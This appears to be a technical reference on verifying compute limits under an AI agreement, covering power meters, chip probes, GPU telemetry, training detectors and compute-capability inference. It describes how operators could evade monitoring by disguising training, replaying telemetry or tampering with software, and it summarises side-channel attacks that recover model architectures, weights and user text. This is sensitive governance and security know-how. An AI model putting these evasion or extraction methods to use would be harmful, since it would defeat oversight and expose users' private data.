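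| Count on site with sampled serial numbers | 3/4 | 0/1 | Move chips before the visit, or keep them at a hidden site |
| Timed location check | 0 for the example cluster, 1 for an unmarked site | 0 | Extract a chip's key |
| Location check through fleet software | 0/3 for the example cluster, 1/3 for an unmarked site | 0/3 | Tamper with the software or its readings |

The full declaration scores 1 for hardware efficiency because the network design gives some indication of how engineers divide work among the chips. If the declaration also showed cable routes and backup supplies, its score for site and capacity would rise to 4.

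The other five secrets score 0 for the example cluster. But algorithmic efficiency would score 1 for an unmarked site, because the chip count would give a rival a loose limit on the compute behind the site's models. Customer data would score about 2 if the form named the companies renting the chips.

An address stays useful to an attacker as long as the building stands, and the operator can undo the disclosure only by moving. Chip counts go out of date faster. A count from June 2025 at Horinger would have been a quarter of the actual number about fourteen months later.

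## Electricity and cooling readings

A chip count gives an upper limit on how much a site could compute. Electricity readings help show how much of that capacity the site used, because every operation takes energy. Nearly all of this energy leaves the chips as heat, so cooling system readings give a second measure of the same activity. How much sensitive information these readings expose depends mostly on where the meter is and how often it reports.

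### Watts per chip

Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. *WattScope*, by Guan, Bashir and colleagues, puts Google's figure at about 1.1, close to the ideal of 1. At 1.2, cooling and other overheads use a fifth as much energy as the computing equipment. Water usage effectiveness is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour used by its computing equipment.

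With a chip count, a site's power reading gives the power behind each chip:

watts per chip = site power ÷ (power usage effectiveness × number of chips)

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). It drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, below its rating of 10.2. That is 1,050 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the server's other processors, memory and fans. At that rate, the example cluster would draw about 105 megawatts for computing, or 126 megawatts at a power usage effectiveness of 1.2. These figures leave out storage and the network between servers, so the true draw would be somewhat higher.

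A site that needed twice as much power, 252 megawatts, for the same work would have less efficient chips or less efficient cooling. That total is consistent with either 2,100 watts per chip at a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 or 1,050 watts per chip at 2.4. A separate meter on the computing equipment would show which. A water reading might also distinguish them, if inspectors knew the site's water usage effectiveness. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, the example cluster would use about 2.5 million litres a day, and chips that drew twice the power would need twice the water. A water reading would reveal almost nothing at sites that cool with very little water.

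Power use per chip is much more sensitive for an AI chip that a country makes for itself and may not sell abroad than for an H100, which anyone can buy and measure. If the state also declares how much computation the site performed, a rival can calculate how many operations the chip performs per joule. The rival can then judge how well the chip is designed and manufactured, and how much new electricity supply the state would need to expand its computing.

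Outsiders currently have to estimate how much power a data center uses per unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger imply about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, but this figure partly reflects assumptions about the chips inside. An official meter reading and chip count would replace the estimate with a measurement.

### Monthly totals and minute-by-minute load

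At 126 megawatts, the example cluster would use about 91 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Latif and colleagues' server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, so the same cluster would use about 20 gigawatt-hours if it sat idle all month. A monthly total therefore shows whether the site was busy. But a total halfway between those figures could mean that all the chips ran for half the month, half of them ran all month, or all of them did lighter work.

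Energy use is also a poor measure of the amount of training. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice for the same number of passes through its data. The server used 123 kilowatt-hours with 512 images in each batch but only 30 with 4,096, because it finished much sooner despite drawing more power.

Readings taken every minute would show when the site was idle, which could sometimes prove compliance. If the example cluster's chips were idle for more than about 32 of the 90 days, the run could not have passed 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even if the chips ran at full 16-bit speed the rest of the time.

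A cluster that ran throughout is harder to judge, because power draw near the top of its range hardly changes with utilisation. Latif and colleagues' server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model. It drew 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that made the chips multiply matrices continuously, which should bring them much closer to their peak arithmetic speed. If that gap is typical, it would be less than one megawatt across the example cluster, and readings from a site meter would be very unlikely to distinguish 40% utilisation from 64%.

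Minute-level readings would still expose some of the laboratory's engineering. If one failure stopped the whole training job, the load would drop from 126 megawatts towards 28 until the job restarted. A rival could count these drops and time each recovery to learn how reliably the laboratory runs a very large job.

The electricity load of a site that serves customers gives a rival a rough record of total customer use, though not of what customers asked. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, simulated a hall of 240 AI servers using a day of request traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server's power jumped as requests came and went, with a standard deviation equal to 58% of its mean. For the whole site the figure was 13%, because the servers' peaks rarely coincided. If the servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 4% (58% ÷ √240).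 Much of the remaining variation was the daily rise and fall in demand, which was still visible in 15-minute readings.

### Rack meters

A rack at Brookhaven holds five of these servers, or 40 chips, so the example cluster would fill 2,500 such racks. Over 90 days, monthly metering would produce three totals, metering the site once a minute would produce about 130,000 readings, and metering every rack once a minute would produce about 324 million.

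WattScope, a system by Guan and colleagues, estimates how much of a server's or rack's power each application uses, often with an average error below about 10%. It uses power readings taken every five minutes and needs no access to the software on the machines, but the site's scheduling system must supply the number and type of applications. Guan and colleagues tested it on data they built from records of ordinary cloud servers, whose loads differ from those of AI chips.

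At an AI site, one customer often fills whole racks, so each meter would record a single customer's electricity use and inspectors might not need a system to separate customers' readings. Even at a site with one developer, rack readings would show how many jobs were running, how large they were and which racks failed most often.

### A probe on one chip

A probe on a chip's power supply can pick up much faster changes than a rack meter. In a study published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200, the H100's successor. The probe belongs to the verifier, so its readings, unlike those from the chip's own counters, do not depend on software that the operator controls.

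They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting. Their detector classified recordings as training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

Training is easiest to distinguish from inference at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights, which it doesn't do during inference. During the update, the chip's speed probably depends on how fast it can move data to and from memory, and its power draw dips.

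The result comes from one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters (weights), whereas developers spread the largest models over thousands of chips. Every training recording contained at least one complete update of the weights, which might take longer than five seconds in a very large run. The inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the token-by-token generation of answers that takes up much of a real service's time. Disguising the workload also lowers the detector's accuracy.

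At 97% accuracy, the detector would also misclassify about 3,000 of the example cluster's 100,000 chips in any five-second window, assuming a probe on every chip. Inspectors could combine readings from many windows and chips, but this helps only if the errors are independent. If the detector misclassifies one kind of work, it may do so on every chip and every day.

### What electromagnetic studies recovered

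Raw recordings from a probe so close to a chip could reveal more than the type of work the chip is doing. A chip's activity also creates magnetic fields and radio signals, which several studies have used to learn about the model it was running. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* inferred the order, type and width of a model's layers from the magnetic signal of a single query.

Distance offers limited protection. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered model architectures from up to six metres away and through walls. On five high-end consumer graphics chips, their system was 97.6% accurate at separating the layers and 94.0% accurate at estimating their settings.

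Weights are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe very close to a chip and extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. They also tested a language model with a billion weights from 25 centimetres away, and from a metre away through glass. In these tests they detected traces of the weights and narrowed down a few individual values using neighbouring ones they already knew. They say this is not yet practical. However, they could clearly see how many tokens the model generated, and that larger batches of requests took longer.

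The largest models have roughly a billion times as many weights as that first layer, so an attacker is more likely to recover a model's architecture than its weights. Even the architecture would be harder to recover in a working data centre, where thousands of similar chips emit signals at once and each may hold only part of a model. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop signals from being read at a distance, but it cannot block a verifier's probe placed inside the shielding.

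### From one chip to a whole building

Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy may not carry over to a building meter. The phases of work differ most clearly in fluctuations slower than 200 cycles a second, which are still far too fast for a meter that reports once a minute. A building meter also measures the combined power use of all the chips, pumps, fans and network equipment. If 100,000 chips fluctuated independently, their combined fluctuation as a share of their total power would be about 316 times smaller than for one chip.

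A single large training job may be an exception, because its chips work in step and their dips in power could add up instead of cancelling. Wilkins and colleagues also expect less smoothing when the load on many servers rises together. A fast meter on the whole site might therefore detect large-scale training quite well. This needs testing on a real cluster, because Wilkins and colleagues simulated only inference, and Latif and colleagues measured one server.

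### What averaging and noise cost the check

Averaging readings over longer periods hides restarts and daily cycles, but it can also hide a breach. Suppose a site of the same size ran 10,000 otherwise idle chips at full power for ten days. That would add less than 3% to the month's electricity use. Hot weather could have a similar effect by raising the site's power usage effectiveness from 1.20 to 1.24. At full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the ten days. That is less than 2% of a 5 × 10²⁶ limit, but more than eight times the 10²⁴ threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. In 15-minute readings, the same work would appear as a step of about 10 megawatts.

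Adding random noise to each reading hides brief events better than lasting ones. With noise of about 100 megawatts on every 15-minute reading, a single restart would be hard to see. But noise averages out, and its effect on the mean of n independent readings is

100 megawatts ÷ √n

Over ten days, or 960 readings, the error falls to about 3 megawatts, so the 10-megawatt step would still be visible. Over the full 90 days, it falls to about 1 megawatt. Inspectors would keep most of the information they need to check a large compute limit, though they might take ten days to notice a problem. Regular patterns, such as a strong daily cycle in customer demand, would also gradually reappear. Both sides would have to trust the source of the noise, since an operator that controlled it could use it to hide real changes.

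The single-chip probe could record less detail with little loss of accuracy. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings 256-fold, to about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. *Kraken*'s language-model tests used radio signals at billions of cycles a second, which a probe this slow could not record. The remaining readings might still reveal the timing of a model's layers, however, so a lower rate would probably protect weights better than architecture.

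### Accounting for the computing

Electricity readings are more useful as part of compute accounting, where inspectors compare them with the work an operator has declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with analog sensors, devices outside the chip that measure physical quantities such as power.

| Method | How inspectors estimate total use | How they credit declared work | Sensitive information they need |
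|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Count the hours that chips were active | Divide declared operations by the best realistic speed | The best utilisation that such work can reach |
| Convert energy to operations | Multiply energy by operations per joule | Credit declared operations, plus a capped allowance for repeated calculations | The chip's energy efficiency |
| Match power patterns | Count the hours that chips were active | Count the hours whose pattern fits a declared job | Detailed power recordings |

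All three still need a separate check that the operator really performed the declared work.

Under the first method, inspectors estimate the utilisation that any laboratory could achieve instead of settling the dispute over this laboratory's 40%. The example cluster has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors assume a utilisation of 50%, the declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have used about 172 million chip-hours, leaving 44 million unexplained. Even if another job had used those hours at 50%, the site's total would be only 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, below the limit. Inspectors could accept this conclusion without seeing the laboratory's speed records if they trusted the 50% figure.

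That figure is open to challenge. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50% utilisation, but that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would also raise the total. An honest but less efficient laboratory would fail a rule that required operators to explain nearly every chip-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such an operator become more efficient, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology. That could expose the more advanced side's methods.

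To convert energy to operations, inspectors need to know how many operations the chips perform per joule, which they cannot easily measure. The example cluster's computing equipment would use about 8.2 × 10¹⁴ joules over the run. The laboratory's declared total implies 3.8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, while the limit corresponds to 6.1 × 10¹¹. The true figure depends on the number format, the chips' clock speed and temperature, and how often they fetch data from memory. Developers also repeat some calculations during training when that is quicker than retrieving stored results, which uses energy without adding to the declared total. If the accelerator is home-grown, its maker may want to hide the efficiency figure that this method requires.

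The third method could expose the most if raw recordings left the site. Inspectors also have to know what pattern a declared job should produce, so they need to run the job on similar, trusted hardware or model it in detail.

Finer measurements generally reduce error, because inspectors don't have to subtract the power of cooling and other equipment. A few standard meters can cover a building, but precise readings from every chip might require the operator to alter its servers and fit thousands of sensors. Baker and colleagues consider external sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing.

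One proposal would protect the operator by using simple, open sensor designs that both sides examine, with physical limits on how much data the sensors can send out. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden functions.

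### Scores

These scores are for the example cluster and assume that the rival state receives the readings and already knows the chip count.

| Form of the reading | Site and capacity | Hardware efficiency | Architecture and recipe | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly site total, electricity or water | 1 | 1 | 0 | Small jobs disappear in the total |
| Site load every minute | 1 | 2 | 0 | Some electricity bypasses the meter |
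| Rack load every minute | 2 | 3 | 0 | Some racks have no trusted meter |
| Chip probe, inspectors hold the recordings | 0 | 3 | 2 | The detector misreads unfamiliar work |
| Sealed chip probe, reports only the type of work | 0 | 1/3 | 0/2 | The same, and the fault is harder to find |

A monthly total would score 2 for hardware efficiency at a site with home-grown accelerators, because it gives a usable estimate of watts per chip. The 2 for architecture is the least certain score. The electromagnetic studies recovered more architectural detail than a 2 implies from small models on single chips, but nobody has shown the same for a model spread over a large cluster.

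The remaining secrets score 0, but customer data would be at risk on a site that serves users. Site load would score 1 and rack load about 2. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model handled each token. It is unclear whether a probe on the power supply could pick up enough detail to do the same, so a cautious scorer would give a sealed probe 0/4.

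Load figures lose much of their value when the operator replaces its chips, but raw recordings may become more revealing as analysis improves. Horvath and colleagues needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings to extract a weight at close range, while earlier work had needed millions. An agreement could therefore require both sides to erase the recordings on site as soon as they accept the result.

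## Usage data reported by the chips

AI chips contain sensors and counters that help engineers find overheating, faults and idle capacity. On Nvidia's chips, ordinary software can read how busy the chip is, how much memory it is using, how much data it exchanges with the rest of the server, and its power draw, temperature and clock speeds. Inspectors could collect this telemetry without installing any equipment.

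Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" reading gives the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. It does not measure the share of peak speed, which is what matters for a compute limit. A chip can show 100% utilisation while doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed.

Telemetry provides more kinds of measurement than a probe on the supply cable, but Gargiulo and Kulp put its rate at tens of updates per second, against millions for the probe. The operator could also hide a job by inventing figures or replaying telemetry recorded during permitted work.

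An outside meter can also pick up activity that the chip's counters miss. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) compared a chip's power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the machine drew about 70 to 80 watts. In some runs disguised as other work, it drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy.

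### Who can read them

A customer who rents chips from a cloud company can usually read those chips' counters without administrator rights. The cloud company can read the counters on all its chips and knows which customer is using each one. The chip maker receives readings only if somebody installs software that sends them.

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia will require at neoclouds outside the United States, is software of this kind. It sends readings from each server to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia offers it free to chip owners, operators and cloud tenants. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia's *Release Notes* add that all the data, including raw readings, is now available through a public programming interface. An operator could therefore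 give an inspector the whole record with little extra work.

Besides power and temperature, that record includes each chip's serial number, each server's name and internet address, hardware errors, and traffic between chips, according to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*. Nvidia says one energy counter helps show which workloads or tenants use the most power.

Another reading on the list, the share of clock cycles in which a chip's tensor cores were active, could settle the dispute over the example cluster's 40%. Tensor cores are the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI work, and a chip reaches its 16-bit peak only if they are active all the time. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic and the average share was below 64%, the run almost certainly stayed within 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

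Repeated calculations could push the laboratory's reading above 40%. In the worst case, repeating the whole prediction step would add two operations per weight per token to the usual six, raising the reading to about 53%, still below 64%. But if inspectors received this reading for each chip, they would also see where the cluster loses time.

### Detecting training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine basic counters, read once a second, are enough to tell if a chip is training a model. The counters did not include tensor-core activity. The researchers recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data centre chip newer than the H100. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulation. In about half of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

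Their detector was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection. It caught 98.9% of training and raised a false alarm on about 3% of everything else. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases, where the evader had studied how an earlier detector worked and the current one had not seen that disguise before. After training on examples of a disguise, the detector recognised it every time.

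Rahman and Tajdari think inspectors have the advantage over operators. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, and therefore more energy. An operator can spread this computation out or slow it down, but cannot train the model without it. The argument seems strongest for the very large runs that a compute limit targets, although none of their tests used more than eight chips.

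After training on data from eight of the nine chip models, the detector was still at least 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. Inspectors could therefore build a detector with their own chips, whereas Kimpson's monitor needed reference recordings from the operator. However, Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips, so the detector may not work on Huawei's.

Knowing whether a chip is training does not show how much computing a run used. The operator of the example cluster already admits to training, so the detector would add little there. It would be more useful at a site of the same size whose operator claims to only serve customers. At full 16-bit speed, 5 × 10²⁶ operations take about 139 million chip-hours, and the site has 216 million available over 90 days. If the detector found clearly fewer than 139 million chip-hours of training, no run at the site could have broken the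 limit in that period. Inspectors would need to allow for training that the detector misses.

### What the readings reveal about a model

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the counters record only physical effects of computation. Reading them gives no access to the weights, training data, training settings or program. This description of the counters is fair, but a rival may still be able to infer some of this information from the readings.

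Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, did this using only power and temperature, two of the nine counters. They took readings about seven times a second, for two minutes at a time, while an Nvidia A40 data centre chip ran one of eight published language models. A program trained on earlier recordings identified the model's family with 89% accuracy on average. Accuracy was about the same when the chip was also running another job.

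Within two of the families, the program also identified without error the number of layers or of attention heads, which are parallel parts of a layer that relate each token to others in the text. Such details can help an attacker cause a model to make mistakes. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the recovered settings to build substitutes for two image-recognition models, then altered images so that the substitutes would misclassify them. On average, about 93% of the attempts also worked on the original models.

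The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound, because the program only had to choose between a few configurations it had already seen, and one family had just two. The largest language models tested had about 3 billion weights, and each ran on a single chip. Earlier tests on a GTX 1660 Ti, a laptop graphics chip, used even smaller models. A new frontier model would not be among the configurations the program had seen, and it would run across many chips. But a rival state could add to those configurations by building plausible designs and recording them on the same type of chip.

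Reading the counters once a second might hide some of the patterns that Chaudhuri and colleagues used. But Rahman and Tajdari's set also includes memory and data transfer, which could reveal a model's size more directly. Even the compliance check may depend on a signal that reveals something about the model. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that power readings from one chip distinguished language-model training from inference and from training an image classifier.

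Nvidia replied to Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry should be off in security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, and chips that several customers share. The company also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Turning telemetry off conflicts with verification, which needs the readings. One compromise would be to block customers' access and keep a protected channel for the monitor.

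### What cloud customers expose

At a site that rents out chips, telemetry also reveals information about the customers' businesses. Power and memory readings show when a customer's training run starts, how often it stops and when it ends. Even if the operator removes the customers' names, a rival may still be able to identify them from the number of chips they rent and the dates of their public announcements.

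The usage data may also reveal the size of a customer's model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes per chip when split evenly across eight chips. The chips have to load this data before they can serve the model, and the data-transfer readings would show the load. An estimate of the number of weights could be wrong by a factor of two or four, because developers can also store each weight in one byte or half a byte.

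Once the service is running, chip readings also show each customer's traffic separately, which a building meter cannot. Suppose a customer finishes a long training run and, three weeks later, several thousand of its chips load a model while receiving almost no requests. A competitor who saw these readings could reasonably expect a product launch soon. Some cloud companies develop competing models, so customers may worry about this even without a foreign inspector.

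Customers who share a chip may also learn about each other from its power readings. Nvidia lets operators divide some chips into slices with separate memory and processing, but the power sensor measures the whole chip. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a customer with only a slice of an Nvidia A100 could read the entire chip's power draw.

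In another experiment, they used such readings to estimate a user's age. The small language model they tested kept a compressed record of each user's earlier messages. That record affected which parts of the model processed later text, and therefore how long the chip took. Using an ordinary account, they sent the same public text to each user's session and monitored the chip's power, without seeing any private messages or replies. For 60 invented people, the average error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 for guessing the median age every time.

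That small improvement required many repeated requests, careful calibration and permission to add text to each session. A real attacker would often lack that permission. Still, Fu and colleagues advise cloud operators to treat whole-chip power readings as customer data, which seems sensible because the readings were never meant to contain anything personal.

Turning telemetry off would not stop every leak between tenants. *PAGE404* (2026) describes identifying, with 72% accuracy, which of 20 language models a neighbouring tenant was running. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes using another chip in the same server to infer the length of a model's answers.

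### Expert choices

More detailed signals can reveal the customers' text itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. The model uses only a few of them for each token, and which ones it uses depends on the text.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a program to reconstruct text from a record of the expert selections made by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The program recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. A simpler program that considered each token separately recovered 63.1%.

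The record is large enough to make this plausible. The model chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and there are 35,960 possible choices per layer. The most that the record can carry for one token is therefore

24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits

Nuriyev and Kulp measured how often the model made each choice and lowered this upper limit to 206 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes at most 17.6 bits, so the record could identify the token even if most of its information was repetitive or irrelevant.

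They assumed that the attacker already had the choices from all 24 layers, so they did not show that anyone could obtain them from a chip's power or activity. They also did not test the program on a different model. A busy chip processes many tokens per second, so readings taken once a second could not record the choices for each token. However, operators may place different experts on different chips, and fast readings from each chip might then show which experts were active. Negotiators who agree to faster readings for accuracy could therefore expose customers' text without intending to.

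### Raw readings or a label

A training detector could run on site and release only its conclusion, like a sealed version of Kimpson's monitor. For a site with 100,000 chips over 90 days, the options differ enormously in how much information they release.

| What leaves the site | Amount | What a rival could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nine readings per chip every second | 7 × 10¹² readings | Each chip's load, failures and idle time |
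| A label per chip every 30 seconds, "training" or "other" | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ labels | When each chip started and stopped training |
| Total chip-hours of training | One number | How much of the site was used for training |
| Whether the total passed 139 million chip-hours | One yes/no answer | Very little |

Nvidia's check for tampering with a chip's configuration already returns only a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence collects signed measurements from the chip, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. The check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

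A training detector could run on the same machines, since other software can read the agent's data locally (Nvidia, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for trusting the detector's results. The operator must be unable to alter the counters before the detector reads them. Each message to the inspectors must be signed and protected against replay. The hardware must confirm that the operator has not replaced the detector with one that labels everything as permitted. They leave the design of that hardware to others.

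Even with such hardware, the inspected state would probably want to examine the detector before running it beside its most valuable work. Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader who knows how the detector works as a disaster scenario, similar to a developer stealing it from a regulator, but between rival states this could be normal from the start. The accuracy of 43% to 87% may then be a better guide than 98.2%, at least for small jobs. The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, but Rahman and Tajdari had not designed those disguises around how it works.

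One response is to keep the raw readings on site under a cryptographic commitment and check them later with a newer detector. The operator could not have tailored its disguise to a detector that did not exist yet. But the site would have to store months of detailed readings, which somebody might steal.

### Scores

These scores are for a case in which the rival state receives the output and already knows the chip count. The customer data column is for a cloud site of the same size, because the example cluster has no customers.

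| Form of the measure | Site and capacity | Hardware efficiency | Architecture and recipe | Customer data | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream from fleet software | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | The operator alters the software or its readings |
| Nine counters from each chip, once a second | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | The operator invents or replays readings |
| Training label for each chip | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0/2 | 2 | The detector misses a disguise |
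| Total chip-hours of training | 0/2 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 1/2 | The same, and the fault is harder to find |
| Yes/no answer for the site | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/2 | The same |

The full stream scores 3 for customer data because server names and internet addresses could identify the tenants. If the rival knew what the model could do, the stream would also score 2 for algorithmic efficiency, because the tensor-core readings give a usable estimate of the compute behind the model. The score of 2 for architecture is uncertain for the same reason as the chip probe's score. Readings detailed enough to show which experts the model used would score 4 for customer data.

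If somebody reconstructs customers' private messages from the readings, the customers cannot make those messages private again. Leaks of launch dates and chip failure rates do less lasting harm, because a launch date loses its value once the product is out and an operator can replace chips whose failure rates have become known.

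## Training compute set beside observed capability

A compute declaration can reveal sensitive information even though it is a single number rather than trillions of chip readings. The laboratory at the example cluster reports 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors compare this figure with the limit, though they still need other measures to check that it is true. Once the laboratory releases its model, anyone can test what the model can do, and a rival that also knows the training compute can estimate the laboratory's algorithmic efficiency.

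Outsiders usually know a model's capabilities but not its training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites missing compute figures as one reason estimates of efficiency are so uncertain. Each declaration would supply the missing figure for one model.

### From a total to an efficiency ratio

A rival could work out the laboratory's edge in four steps.

1. Test the model on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and combine the scores into one number on a capability index.
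2. Find other developers' models at the same level, and the compute that each of them took.
3. Divide that compute by the declared total.
4. Convert the ratio into time, using an estimate of how quickly the field reduces the compute it needs for a given capability:

months = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly reduction)

Suppose a rival needed 10²⁷ operations to reach the level of the example cluster's model. That run must predate the agreement, since it would now break the limit. The laboratory's edge is then 10²⁷ ÷ (3.1 × 10²⁶), or about 3.2 times. This equals about 13 months of progress if the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, or about 8 months if it falls sixfold. For comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

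The first step is harder than it looks, because developers rarely test their models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting one statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

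If no rival model sits at exactly the right level, a second equation can correct for the difference:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models by comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With that k, the 3.2-fold edge corresponds to only 0.2 units of capability, roughly the gap between the best and tenth-best models in late 2025. An error of 0.1 units in a model's capability would change the ratio by a factor of 1.8.

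Before release, a rival can also use the same equation to guess a model's capability from its declared compute. If the laboratory's previous model took 10²⁶ operations, the extra compute alone should add about 0.19 units, or a third of what the best models gain in a year.

### Six times weights times tokens

For step 2, a rival state can ask its own laboratories for their totals. For anyone else's models, it has to estimate them, and the usual shortcut is the rule of thumb from the start of this reference:

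training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The formula works quite well for open models. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the initial training of a version of DeepSeek-R1 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The estimate can be far off if the developer doesn't report how many times it passed through its training data, because every pass adds to the total. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* quotes Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-2, whose developer, OpenAI, never reported the number of passes. Other sources give 12, 20 or 100. With 1.5 billion weights and about 10.7 billion tokens of text, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10²¹ to 9.6 × 10²¹ operations.

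The formula also omits the extra work of relating tokens to each other in very long texts. It fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model writes many trial answers and learns only from their results. Writing these answers takes far fewer operations per token than the formula assumes, and the developer may discard many of them. *Training compute thresholds*, a report for the European Commission, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating training compute and calls for standard methods.

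A rival can also apply the formula to the declared total. Dividing 3.1 × 10²⁶ by six gives the product of weights and tokens, about 5.2 × 10²⁵, but doesn't reveal either number alone. The comment on DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the best balance is about 40 tokens per weight for a conventional design and perhaps 240 for one that uses a small fraction of its weights at a time. If the laboratory followed one of those ratios, its model uses about 0.5 to 1.1 trillion weights per token.

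A developer exposes more by showing how it calculated its training compute than by reporting only the total. European rules on AI models let developers calculate compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture, within a 30% margin of error, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An inspector learns the number of weights and tokens from the architecture calculation, or the laboratory's hardware utilisation from the hardware calculation.

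### How fast the field improves

The conversion into months depends on the yearly reduction, and estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

Ho and colleagues held k fixed and measured how quickly b rose among the most capable models. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year, but the estimates range from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation is used to set k. When they measured the most efficient models instead, the central estimate was ninefold.

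The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI, looked only at how fast the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached each of a series of capability levels. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

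Estimates for individual capability levels in that analysis ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which is a bad sign for the method. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one critic blamed two models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. The critic then forecast a roughly 13-fold reduction over the following year for one capability level, so the two sides' estimates were closer than their argument suggested.

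Lower estimates come from narrower measurements. Gundlach studied a public competition to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, and inferred that training efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2, or 2.2 with better data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices users pay to run models at a given level of performance. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimates that the efficiency of running models improves by a factor of about 3 a year, which is only a rough guide to training efficiency.

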